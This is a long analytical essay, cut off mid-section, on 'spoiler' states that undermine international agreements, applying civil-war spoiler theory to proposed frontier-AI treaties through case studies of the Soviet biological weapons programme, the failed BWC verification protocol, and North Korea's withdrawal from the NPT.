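# Spoiler states and the fragility of international AI safety agreements

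## What a spoiler state is and how it differs from a free rider

A spoiler state is one that expects to gain if an international agreement fails and acts to make it fail. The idea comes from research on civil wars, but it fits any agreement in which each side holds back on the understanding that the others will too. Most proposals for international limits on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time) are of this kind. They would typically have states cap or report the computing power, or "compute", used to train such systems, and let outsiders check. A state that cheated could pull ahead while its rivals complied.

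Governments have broken, left, blocked or discredited agreements in other fields, or have been accused of doing so. The Soviet Union secretly breached the Biological Weapons Convention. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while Iran took a different course. Syria and Russia contested the work of the chemical weapons inspectors, and some states broke cyber norms they had endorsed. Other cases involve climate and ozone treaties, a 2025 vote on shipping emissions, the blocked 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, and refusals to join in governing frontier AI itself. Few of these governments would accept the label "spoiler", and some of their reasons deserve consideration.

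### Stedman's typology

*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 2000, reprinted from a 1997 article) defines spoilers as leaders or factions who see a coming peace as a threat to their power, beliefs or interests and "use violence to undermine attempts to achieve it". On this definition, spoilers can exist only after at least two warring parties have publicly committed themselves to a pact. About 300,000 people died after Angola's peace collapsed in 1992, and more than 800,000 died after Rwanda's collapsed in 1994.

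An inside spoiler signs the agreement and then fails to carry out key obligations, while an outside spoiler stays away or is shut out and openly attacks the process. Inside spoilers tend to work by stealth because they want the process to continue as long as it strengthens them against their adversary. They have to comply enough to look sincere while keeping the means to fight. Much the same description fits a state that signs an arms treaty and keeps a hidden programme.

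Stedman then sorts spoilers by what they want and how firmly they are committed to it. A limited spoiler has a specific demand, such as a share of power or redress for a grievance, though it may refuse to bargain over that demand. His example is RENAMO, the Mozambican rebel movement that signed a peace agreement in 1992 and then boycotted its implementation for three months. Its leader, Afonso Dhlakama, badly wanted recognition as a legitimate national politician. The UN's envoy, Aldo Ajello, offered him that recognition and money from a $15 million Italian fund to turn the movement into a political party. Dhlakama kept finding new grievances and tried to boycott the 1994 election shortly before it was held. Zimbabwe and South Africa told him bluntly that they would not accept obstruction. RENAMO took part in the election and, after losing, entered parliament.

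A greedy spoiler wants more when the risks and likely losses are low, and less when they are high. UNITA, the Angolan rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi, is an example. Savimbi won about 40 percent of the presidential vote in September 1992 against the incumbent's 49.5 percent, alleged fraud, and went back to war with an army he had kept intact during the transition. Officials in Washington assumed he wanted a better deal and pressed the government to share power. American diplomats in Angola thought he wanted the whole country and advised an ultimatum. The officials in Washington prevailed, and in Stedman's judgement the offers convinced Savimbi that the world would tolerate a new war. He returned to negotiations more than a year later, after the Angolan army had reversed his gains and the UN had imposed sanctions.

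No concession is enough to satisfy a total spoiler. The Khmer Rouge, who had killed nearly two million Cambodians while in power, signed the 1991 Paris accords but supported them only insofar as they offered a way back to power. In 1992 they refused to disarm and demanded that the UN dismantle the rival administration. The UN mission judged that demand illegitimate, redeployed its troops to protect the upcoming election, and held it in May 1993 without the Khmer Rouge. China and Thailand, the group's former patrons, backed the election.

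Stedman describes three ways to respond to a spoiler. Inducement gives the spoiler what it asks for, whether protection, benefits or recognition. Socialisation sets norms of acceptable conduct and uses rewards, penalties and steady persuasion to make the spoiler keep to them. Coercion ranges from military force to a threat to withdraw peacekeepers. It also includes what Stedman calls the "departing train", a method the UN used in Cambodia, in which the peace process goes ahead on schedule whether or not the spoiler takes part. He recommends inducement for limited spoilers and long-term socialisation for greedy ones, with enough coercion to set limits. For total spoilers he sees only force or the departing train as options, since concessions make them stronger. He finds that mediators tend to use inducement by default, without asking which type of spoiler they face.

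### What the critics say

All of this depends on a correct diagnosis, and the evidence for diagnosis is poor. Stedman worked from five cases, called his findings provisional, and conceded that the same breach can come from fear, greed or a plan to wreck the deal. In *The Perils of Profiling*, Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major went further, arguing that a faction's type explains less than its opportunities do. A faction with total aims will settle if it cannot win, and one with modest aims may demand more if the balance of power shifts in its favor.

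In a chapter of *Challenges to peacebuilding* (Newman and Richmond 2006), Marie-Joëlle Zahar makes the related argument that parties join a peace process for particular reasons and turn to violence when those reasons lapse. In her reading, Savimbi signed because of what he expected to win and found after the vote that war might get him more. Stedman puts more weight on Savimbi's personality, which he describes as paranoid and megalomaniac. The two accounts are closer than they look, because a greedy spoiler by definition responds to incentives. The critics' case is stronger against the limited and total types, whose aims Stedman treats as more or less fixed. If they are right, an agreement's designers should worry less about which governments are untrustworthy and more about what would make a trustworthy one change its mind.

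Some scholars also criticize the word "spoiler" itself. Newman and Richmond point out that the label often comes from a party's opponents, or from outside powers with their own interests, and that the terms on offer may be unfair. They conclude that spoiling is "more an issue of tactics, not actors". In a companion article, *Peace Building and Spoilers* (2006), they add that some parties given the label want to improve a settlement rather than destroy it. Karin Aggestam, another contributor to their book, finds it hard to distinguish spoiling from hard bargaining.

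This objection applies fairly strongly to AI. If the leading states proposed to freeze training compute at present levels, a state with few advanced chips could reasonably say that the freeze would make its disadvantage permanent. To outsiders, its refusal would look much like attempted sabotage. So it seems wiser to use "spoiler" to describe a state's conduct towards a particular agreement, and to report the government's own reasons alongside it, than to use the word to describe the country itself.

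### From armed factions to states

Research on civil wars already treats states as spoilers, but mostly as outsiders interfering in another country's peace. Ogutcu Fu (2020) argues in *State Intervention, External Spoilers, and the Durability of Peace Agreements* that governments that intervened in a war continue to influence their wartime ally after a settlement. Spoiling a treaty differs in several ways because the state is itself a party, or could be one.

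Violence is no longer part of the definition. A state can ruin an agreement with a hidden laboratory, a letter of withdrawal, a vote or a press campaign. Zahar notes that some spoiling is peaceful even in civil wars. Bosnian Serb governments delayed the return of refugees that the Dayton peace agreement required. They told outsiders that they lacked control on the ground, while presenting the delay to their voters as proof of loyalty. Governments fairly often give such conflicting accounts in treaty politics too.

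A more serious change is the loss of the custodian, Stedman's word for the outside powers and organisations that oversee a peace. His successful cases all had one, usually the UN, with troops, money and some authority to rule on whose demands were legitimate. A treaty among major powers has no such outside body. The states able to enforce the rules are themselves members, and one of them may be the spoiler or its protector. Stedman thought a spoiler's patrons could be both the greatest liability in managing it and a source of leverage.

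The word "total" also changes meaning when applied to states. The Khmer Rouge was a total spoiler because it wanted all of Cambodia. A state may be moderate in most of its foreign policy and still reject one agreement whatever concessions it is offered, for instance because it regards the technology as essential to its survival. "Total" then describes the state's position on that agreement, which a new government can change. Stedman allows that a new leader may turn a total spoiler into a limited one if the old leader was the source of the trouble. Domestic rivalry can also lead a state to spoil an agreement. Pearlman's *Spoiling Inside and Out* shows how competing factions in a non-state movement join or spoil negotiations to gain ground against each other, and ministries and parties probably sometimes do the same.

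Stedman's "departing train" strategy, going ahead without the spoiler, is probably the most usable of his responses against a powerful state, since nobody is going to defeat such a state by force. Its known drawback is dependence on the parties that do take part. In Cambodia, the UN came to depend on those parties, above all the incumbent government. That government assaulted and killed opposition members during the campaign and, after losing the vote, threatened renewed war to get a larger share of power than it had won. An AI agreement that went ahead without one large state would depend heavily on the remaining ones in much the same way.

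### Free riders, hold-outs and states that leave on principle

A free rider enjoys an agreement's benefits without contributing to it. It would most like the agreement to work without its help, and would least like to have no working agreement. For example, a country that benefits from other countries' emissions cuts without making its own is free riding, and it has no reason to discourage those cuts. A spoiler would rather the agreement fail than succeed, with or without its help.

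Secret cheating complicates this distinction. A state that secretly builds forbidden weapons may be content for the treaty to stay in force, because it restrains the state's rivals. In that respect, the state resembles a free rider. But unlike a free rider, it deprives the other members of the safety from the weapon that they signed the treaty to get, while they continue to bear the burden of complying. An agreement must therefore count as having failed when it no longer serves its purpose, even if it formally remains in force.

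A hold-out is a state that stays outside an agreement because it objects on principle, finds the terms too burdensome, or hopes for better ones. It may still want the agreement to succeed. A state that withdraws on principle announces its objection, follows the treaty's procedure for leaving, and lets the others carry on. Staying out or leaving does not by itself make a state a spoiler. It is reasonable to suspect a government of spoiling when it puts effort into actions that benefit it only if the agreement fails for everyone, such as threatening third countries that plan to join or attacking the inspectors' honesty in cases that do not concern it. Another sign is that it raises its demands each time the others meet them.

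The distinction matters in practice because each group responds to different treatment. Making compliance less burdensome, or excluding non-members from the benefits, may bring in a free rider. Better terms may bring in a hold-out. With a spoiler, either approach could fail or make matters worse, as the offers to Savimbi did. The categories can still overlap. If enough states free ride, the agreement collapses even though none of them wanted it to. This is close to what Roger Mac Ginty, writing on Northern Ireland in Newman and Richmond's volume, calls accidental spoiling.

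The most obvious thing a state might gain by wrecking an agreement is a lead over states that restrain themselves. In frontier AI, that could mean months of training and research while others pause, and the value of that lead depends on how quickly an advantage in AI compounds. A state might also gain bargaining power, because a government that can stop a deal can demand concessions for letting it through, much as Dhlakama did with his grievances. Some states would gain revenue by selling what the agreement restricts or by hosting companies that want to escape it. UNITA's diamond mines paid for its return to war, whereas RENAMO had no comparable income, which helps explain why inducement worked on RENAMO but failed on UNITA. And if a rival sponsored the agreement, its collapse would damage that rival's standing.

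### Verification, attribution and the veto

Four terms from treaty practice recur in any discussion of enforcement.

Verification means checking that other parties keep the rules, using methods such as declarations, routine inspections, satellite images and sensors. No method is perfect, and making one more sensitive usually produces more false alarms. A spoiler can cite these as proof that the whole system is unreliable.

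Attribution means publicly establishing which state committed a violation. Inspectors may prove that a banned weapon was used without proving who used it. An intelligence agency may know who did it but refuse to reveal how it knows.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site that another party finds suspicious. The short notice leaves little time to move evidence. It also worries honest hosts, who fear for their military and commercial secrets and may suspect the accuser of seeking them.

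Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects, so each state has a veto. Governments accept the rule because they do not want a majority to bind them on national security. The rule suits a spoiler well because it can block a decision without persuading any other state.

### When penalties deter cheating

A rough inequality shows how these pieces fit together. It is an illustration with invented numbers and does not estimate any real case. A state that weighs gains against losses will refrain from cheating if

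P(detected) × P(believed) × P(acted on) × penalty > gain

"Believed" is the chance that other governments accept the evidence once inspectors have it, and "acted on" is the chance that they impose the penalty once they accept the evidence. If the gain from cheating is 10 and the penalty is 40, in the same unit, deterrence requires the product of the three probabilities to exceed 0.25. A spoiler can make belief less likely through disinformation (false or misleading claims spread on purpose to discredit the evidence or the inspectors), and it can make action less likely through its own veto or a friendly state's.

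| Situation | Detected | Believed | Acted on | Expected penalty | Deters a gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 23.0 | Yes |
| Disinformation only | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.8 | Yes |
| Veto only | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 11.5 | Yes |
| Disinformation and veto | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 6.4 | No |
| The same, with perfect detection | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 8.0 | No |

In this example, deterrence fails only when both forms of interference occur together. The last row matters most for AI, where much of the technical effort goes into detection, because it shows that even perfect detection cannot restore deterrence once belief and action have fallen this far. The members would have to raise the penalty above 62.5 or strengthen the later steps.

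The inequality assumes that the state can judge the odds and does not mind risk, and that the penalty arrives soon enough to matter. It also assumes that getting caught only hurts the cheat, which can be false for a total spoiler. Such a state may want to be exposed if that would frighten the other members into leaving.

Suppose the agreement's collapse is worth a further 40 to the spoiler, and an exposed violation has a 0.5 chance of causing it. Without disinformation or a veto, the chance that others detect and believe the violation is 0.72, so exposure brings the spoiler an average of 0.72 × 0.5 × 40 = 14.4. Its total expected gain rises to 24.4, just above the expected penalty of 23. If the collapse were worth more than 64, exposure would benefit the spoiler overall, and better detection would make cheating more attractive.

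In early April 1994 the UN warned that it would withdraw its peacekeepers from Rwanda unless the parties carried out their peace accords. The threat worked on President Juvénal Habyarimana, whom Stedman regards as a limited spoiler who preferred peace, and on 6 April he agreed to install the promised transitional government. The threat could not restrain the CDR, the Hutu extremist party outside the accords, because it stood to gain from a UN departure. Assassins killed Habyarimana that night and the genocide began. Stedman concludes that threatening to abandon a peace process gives a total spoiler such as the CDR a veto over it.

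A treaty has the same weakness if its members respond to cheating mainly by withdrawing. They do better if they can punish the cheater and keep the agreement running among themselves. In the example above, cutting the chance of collapse from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the spoiler's total expected gain to about 12.9, and the penalty deters it again. Keeping the agreement running may be very hard with frontier AI, because the members would have to keep restraining themselves while a state they had just caught cheating might be pulling ahead.

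## The Soviet Union's secret breach of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban the production of an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, and the Soviet Union helped to write it. A few months before signing, Soviet leaders approved a large expansion of their biological weapons programme, which they continued in breach of the treaty until the Soviet state collapsed. Western governments suspected cheating for years but had little idea of its scale until a scientist defected in 1989.

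### A treaty without inspectors

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that Britain's draft treaty banned research as well as production and provided for on-site inspections. The Soviet Union at first opposed a separate treaty on biological weapons but changed its position in 1971. It then settled the final text with the United States, and the two governments dropped both provisions. Moscow had long resisted foreign inspectors on its territory. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, so the United States gave up little more by signing, and it may have preferred a treaty it could not verify to no treaty. Compliance is also hard to verify because a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant, and neither looks unusual in satellite images.

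A party that suspected another of cheating could ask for consultations under Article V, or complain under Article VI to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and ask it to investigate. In the previous section's inequality, a Soviet planner in 1972 could set the chance of detection low and the chance of action close to zero, so the size of the penalty hardly mattered.

### The hidden programme

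Leitenberg dates the decision to expand the Soviet biological weapons programme to the end of 1971, under Leonid Brezhnev. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places it between 1969 and 1971. The new programme had 40 to 50 sites, run by the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and by Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Leitenberg and Zilinskas put its staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their 2012 history in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

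The programme's cover story had two layers, which Leitenberg describes in slides for CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland. The "open legend" was that a Biopreparat institute did civilian work, and the "closed legend" was that it did defensive research. Only staff with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was offensive. At Vector, one of the main institutes, 30 of 4,200 employees had that clearance. About 15 percent of the work was in fact civilian, which gave the institutes something to tell the local population. A senior scientist in the programme later said that only an infant could have failed to see what the work was for. But the cover story could work even if the staff saw through it, because it only had to give outsiders an innocent explanation for whatever they saw. A forbidden AI project inside a commercial data centre would have a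 similar cover.

Nobody outside the Soviet leadership knows for certain why it breached the convention. Leitenberg's slides give two possible reasons. The end of the American programme offered a chance of unilateral advantage, and scientists who wanted money for molecular genetics found that the military would fund them. This is roughly what Greenhill and Major's emphasis on opportunity would predict.

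The United States may also have encouraged the Soviet programme. Until mid-1971 American agencies used a double agent to feed Moscow the false story that the United States had kept a secret biological weapons programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the 2012 book, reports the book's view that this deception may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that the deception had no effect on the Soviet decision, partly because the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention it. Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is fairly weak evidence about 1971, though he also relied on interviews with former officials and scientists.

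### Sverdlovsk and the tainted meat

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) identified 66 people who died of anthrax in the spring of 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow. Reports of an epidemic reached the Western press in early 1980. American agencies attributed it to a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology site in the city. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Later that year, Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals described an outbreak among livestock south of the city and people who had fallen ill after eating infected animals.

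The story was hard to dismiss because part of it was true. Livestock had died of anthrax south of Sverdlovsk, and the disease had been present in the region since before the 1917 revolution. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had worked on the outbreak came to the United States and reported 96 cases, 64 of them fatal. They attributed 79 cases to eating meat and 17 to skin contact. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and several of his later co-authors took part in the meetings and found the doctors' case plausible, but wanted more evidence.

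The Carter and Reagan administrations sent Moscow six or seven formal protests. The Soviet foreign ministry responded by presenting the accusation itself as the threat to the treaty. In his slides for CISSM, Leitenberg paraphrases its replies as "You are harming the BWC" and "You are destroying détente."

Meselson's team reached the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Local medical officials said the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records, so the team reconstructed the cases from other sources. It checked a list of 68 dead, which the Russian government used to compensate families, against gravestones and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. Jeanne Guillemin directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 people on the list, and with nine survivors or their relatives. The team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died and 11 had survived.

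An airborne leak should sicken people downwind of a single place, whereas bad meat should sicken them wherever families bought and ate it. The researchers knew the home and workplace of 66 patients (by coincidence the same number as the deaths) and mapped where each had probably spent the daytime in the week of 2 April 1979. Fifty-seven had probably been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip. Five patients who lived and worked elsewhere had attended reserve classes at an army base inside it. Those classes began on Monday 2 April, which helped to narrow down the date of exposure.

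Weather records from the city's airport narrowed the date further. Between the start of those classes and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along the line of the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2 percent of readings showed wind from that direction. The six villages where animals had died lay along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres from the military site. The livestock deaths had been the best evidence for the meat story, but they fit the leak better.

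The map and the wind data make a very strong case, but they came fifteen years after the event, when the government that had told the story no longer existed. The team needed permission to enter the city, families who would talk and an official list of names. It had none of these until after the Soviet Union had collapsed and could no longer be penalised. Even in 1992 the Russian government contradicted itself. The press quoted President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. The chairman of the disarmament committee Yeltsin had set up then expressed doubt that the cause was military.

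### Defectors, an admission and the trilateral visits

Western intelligence on the programme was "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s, according to the history that FAS summarises, and it improved only a little in the 1980s. That changed after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and spent several months answering questions. His case is a reason to take whistleblowers seriously as a source on secret AI projects.

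Britain and the United States privately confronted Moscow in the spring of 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which senior officials, including President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher, pressed Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister to close the programme. Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Military officials were also lying to him. Biopreparat's deputy director, Kanatjan Alibekov (known as Ken Alibek after he defected in 1992), delivered the programme's draft reply to the foreign ministry. According to the CISSM slides, the deputy minister, Viktor Karpov, told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

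Washington and London now believed the evidence but chose not to publish it. Gorbachev had made large concessions on other weapons and was losing ground to hardliners, and in Leitenberg's view the two governments did not want to weaken him further. Because they kept the evidence private, the Soviet Union did not have to use its Security Council veto. Governments would probably also have other interests at stake in any dispute with a major power over AI.

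In 1992, under American pressure, Yeltsin admitted publicly that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that the programme had continued until March of that year. He decreed its end and promised to dismiss the officials in charge, but left them in place. After further defections, the United States and Britain concluded that the work was still going on. In a joint statement that September, the American, British and Russian governments recorded Russia's assurances that it had ended offensive research, halved the staff of its military biological programmes and cut their research funding by 30 percent. The three governments also agreed on visits to any non-military biological site at any time.

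A British minister told Parliament that British and American experts had visited five non-military sites by April 1994 (Hansard, 1994). Access to military sites was harder to obtain, because Russian negotiators insisted on first settling definitions and rules for the visits. They said the lack of such rules had led the visitors to make false accusations. They also demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas, which had some basis because the agreement provided for reciprocity. But the Russian defence ministry and the military-industrial officials behind the programme kept reversing concessions made by Russia's diplomats, and the talks ended in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

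The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* quotes a later assessment by David Kelly, a British expert who took part in the visits. He thought the process was a significant achievement because it had produced evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991, but wrote that it had "failed dramatically" because Russia never fully accounted for the old programme or for what it had inherited. Zilinskas reports that since Vladimir Putin became president, senior Russian officials have gone back to calling the Soviet programme purely defensive.

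### How the United States stopped the protocol

By then most parties wanted to add the missing inspections. A group of government experts listed 21 possible measures between 1992 and 1993. From January 1995, negotiators met 24 times to draft a binding protocol. Bill Clinton and Yeltsin endorsed the effort in a joint statement in September 1998 (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998).

*Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) describes the compromise text that the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, circulated in March 2001. States would have declared their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and production plants each year. A new international organisation would have made up to 120 randomly selected visits a year, with no more than seven to any one country. It could also have investigated suspected violations, but negotiators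 never fully settled when an investigation could go ahead or how much access investigators would have.

On 25 July 2001 the United States rejected the compromise text, the longer draft behind it and any further negotiation on such a document. In a statement quoted by Dando and Whitby (2024), its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance and would do little to deter a determined cheat, while visits would put national security and commercial secrets at risk. The United States had maintained since 1991 that the convention could not be verified, but the Clinton administration had still seen some value in a protocol that made cheating harder and riskier. Zanders and colleagues add that the United States also rejected the protocol because it was running secret biodefence projects of questionable legality under the convention and did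 not want to open them to scrutiny.

The European Union and Australia rejected the claims that the protocol's drawbacks outweighed its benefits and that no change could make the text acceptable. China, Cuba and Iran criticised the decision most harshly, though they had wanted to keep working from the longer draft, which many delegates saw as a delaying tactic. Iran had also objected to export controls outside the treaty. Some independent institutes in Washington also thought the protocol was weak.

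The Soviet record gives some support to each side. At seven visits a year, inspectors would have needed about six or seven years to see every Soviet site once, even if Moscow had declared them all, which favours the American argument. But visits in the early 1990s did produce evidence, and a programme that has to keep dozens of sites ready for outside visitors is more expensive and more likely to make a mistake. Defectors had told the visitors in the 1990s what to look for, though, and random visits would lack that help. The protocol would probably have made a Soviet-style programme harder to run but not impossible, which was close to the Clinton administration's case for it.

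The situation worsened in December, at the end of the convention's review conference. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, reports that less than two hours before the conference was due to close, the American delegation offered annual meetings on condition that the parties end the negotiating group's mandate. Many delegates saw this as a deliberate attempt to derail the conference. It adjourned for almost a year with its final declaration, in Tóth's words, "95 percent ready".

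By the definition used here, the United States was a spoiler towards the protocol, since it wanted the negotiation to end and acted to end it. That does not imply that it was cheating on the convention, as the Soviet Union had. It had sincere doubts about the protocol, secrets to protect and a veto under the consensus rule. The other states could have gone ahead without it, as the UN did without the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia, but Rissanen saw no sign that the majority would even resort to a vote. A protocol that left out the country with perhaps the largest biotechnology industry would have been worth much less to them.

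### Russia's complaint about laboratories in Ukraine

In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia itself used the convention's complaint procedures, alleging that the United States and Ukraine were running a military biological programme in Ukrainian laboratories. As Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* (2022) recounts, Russia convened a formal consultative meeting under Article V in September, which ended inconclusively because the parties disagreed on whether the allegations had merit. In October, Russia filed a complaint under Article VI and asked the Security Council to set up an investigative commission.

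The United States had paid for work at Ukrainian laboratories. Washington and Kyiv said the money went to public health and the safe handling of dangerous samples, under a programme that had grown out of efforts to dismantle Soviet weapons sites. UN disarmament officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted for the resolution, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without the vetoes.

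Russia says it followed the treaty's procedure for complaints by consulting first and then asking for an investigation. Its critics call its claims about Ukraine disinformation, as they do its attacks on chemical weapons inspectors in Syria. The history supports the critics. The CISSM slides list dozens of false Soviet allegations against the United States from 1949 onwards, and cite Central Committee documents from 1953 describing how officials fabricated the charges about the Korean War. The claims about Ukraine, like the story about meat at Sverdlovsk, started from something real, in this case American funding.

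An innocent state has trouble clearing itself under such a treaty. Georgia, whose American-backed Lugar Center had attracted similar suspicion, invited foreign experts to visit it in 2018. According to the working paper on the visit (United Nations, 2018), the team was there to gain confidence and would not formally judge compliance. Rissanen had argued in 2002 that American accusations of cheating by other states strengthened the case for inspections, because a standing body could test accusations and leave less room for unsubstantiated ones. The same argument applies to Russia's accusations twenty years later.

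### The working group and the proposal for AI verification

In December 2022 the parties put verification back on the agenda by setting up a working group with seven topics, including compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). President Trump surprised the diplomats involved on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This looked like a change of policy after more than two decades of American opposition. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the parties to stop analysing the details and use the political opening.

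The United States gave hardly any details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on a specialist blog, notes that the White House and State Department published no plan, and that the American delegation brought no working paper to the December 2025 talks but held a lunchtime event in Geneva instead. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. An audience member asked how to make sure that an AI system worked and how to maintain confidence in it, but the officials avoided the question.

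That question matters more than the software. AI might well raise the chance of detection by helping inspectors compare declarations with publications and purchases. But the parties would have to trust the model, its data and whoever ran it, and an accused government could challenge all three at once. The Soviet foreign ministry had fewer grounds for dispute when it held off American protests over Sverdlovsk for a decade.

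The Geneva event took place on 15 December 2025. That year's meeting of the parties sat only on that day because Russia had blocked its agenda. The working group had also failed to finish its report, and it scheduled three more sessions for 2026. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed, at least provisionally, on 93.5 percent of the text, including nearly all of the part on compliance and verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). Italy's ambassador, Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process might collapse without a deal in December.

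The last session opened on 7 December 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, so that the next review conference could adopt the report in 2027. A single objection could block the report at either stage. Even if it passes, the parties will have agreed only to discuss how to verify compliance with the convention, roughly where they stood in the early 1990s.

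## North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran's different course

Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has inspectors. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons while they pursue disarmament. Every other member gives up such weapons and opens its nuclear material to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which reports serious violations to the UN Security Council. Inspectors caught North Korea in breach within months of starting work there in 1992. North Korea later became the first state to leave the treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors also found Iran in breach. Iran has never left the treaty, but it has kept inspectors out of its most important sites since Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025.

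### Plutonium that did not match

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. In the meantime, it started a small reactor at Yongbyon and built much of a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. In its first declaration, in May 1992, North Korea admitted that it had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1990.

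Inspectors sampled both the plutonium and the liquid waste, which would have matched if North Korea's declaration had been true. They did not match, and the IAEA concluded that North Korea had undeclared plutonium. Samples from two nearby sites that looked like waste stores might have shown how much. According to a United Nations account, North Korea refused access to the sites, saying they were military installations.

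In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, demanded a special inspection, the agency's nearest equivalent to a challenge inspection. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, most Council members seemed ready to forbid North Korea to leave or to make nuclear weapons, but China objected. The resolution the Council passed in May only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect.

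The special inspection never took place. In May 1994 North Korea hastily unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that stopped inspectors from determining whether this was the first core, as it claimed, or whether an earlier one had already supplied plutonium.

### The Agreed Framework

The United States was preparing to attack Yongbyon when former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994 and found the government willing to negotiate. Under the Agreed Framework of 21 October, North Korea froze the reactor, the reprocessing plant and two larger reactors under construction, and promised to dismantle them eventually. The United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bomb material, and to supply heavy fuel oil. Both governments agreed to move towards normal relations. IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously to monitor the freeze.

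The deal postponed the question of the missing plutonium. North Korea did not have to satisfy the IAEA about its past nuclear activities until it was due to receive the new reactors' key nuclear parts. In 2000 the agency estimated that the necessary checks would take three or four years. Under the schedule as it stood in 2002, the first parts were due in mid-2005, so the checks had to begin by mid-2002, but North Korea had not agreed even to discuss them. The American side was also late. The first reactor was supposed to be ready in 2003, but Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* puts its likely start at 2008 or later.

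In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other usual route to a bomb, and said its diplomats had admitted it. The consortium building the reactors stopped the oil shipments, starting in December. That month North Korea ended the freeze, cut the seals, disabled the cameras and, on 27 December, ordered the inspectors out.

### Leaving under Article X

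Article X of the treaty lets a party withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party must give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and state what the events are. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. It complained of American threats, including the threat of a pre-emptive nuclear attack. In a statement quoted by PBS (2003), it called the withdrawal "self-defense" and said it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons.

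Lawyers disagreed about whether the withdrawal was valid. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, pointed out that each party judges for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger. International custom may require it to judge in good faith, but the treaty does not appoint anyone to check. Even the short notice might not void the withdrawal, because the treaty frames notice as a promise rather than a condition of withdrawal.

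Bunn and Rhinelander read the withdrawal clause more strictly, based on its drafting history. American and Soviet negotiators took most of it from the 1963 test ban treaty, then added requirements to notify the Security Council and give reasons for withdrawing. Brazil complained that these requirements would limit the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed that they would, and justified them by citing the Council's responsibility for peace. On this reading, the Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it.

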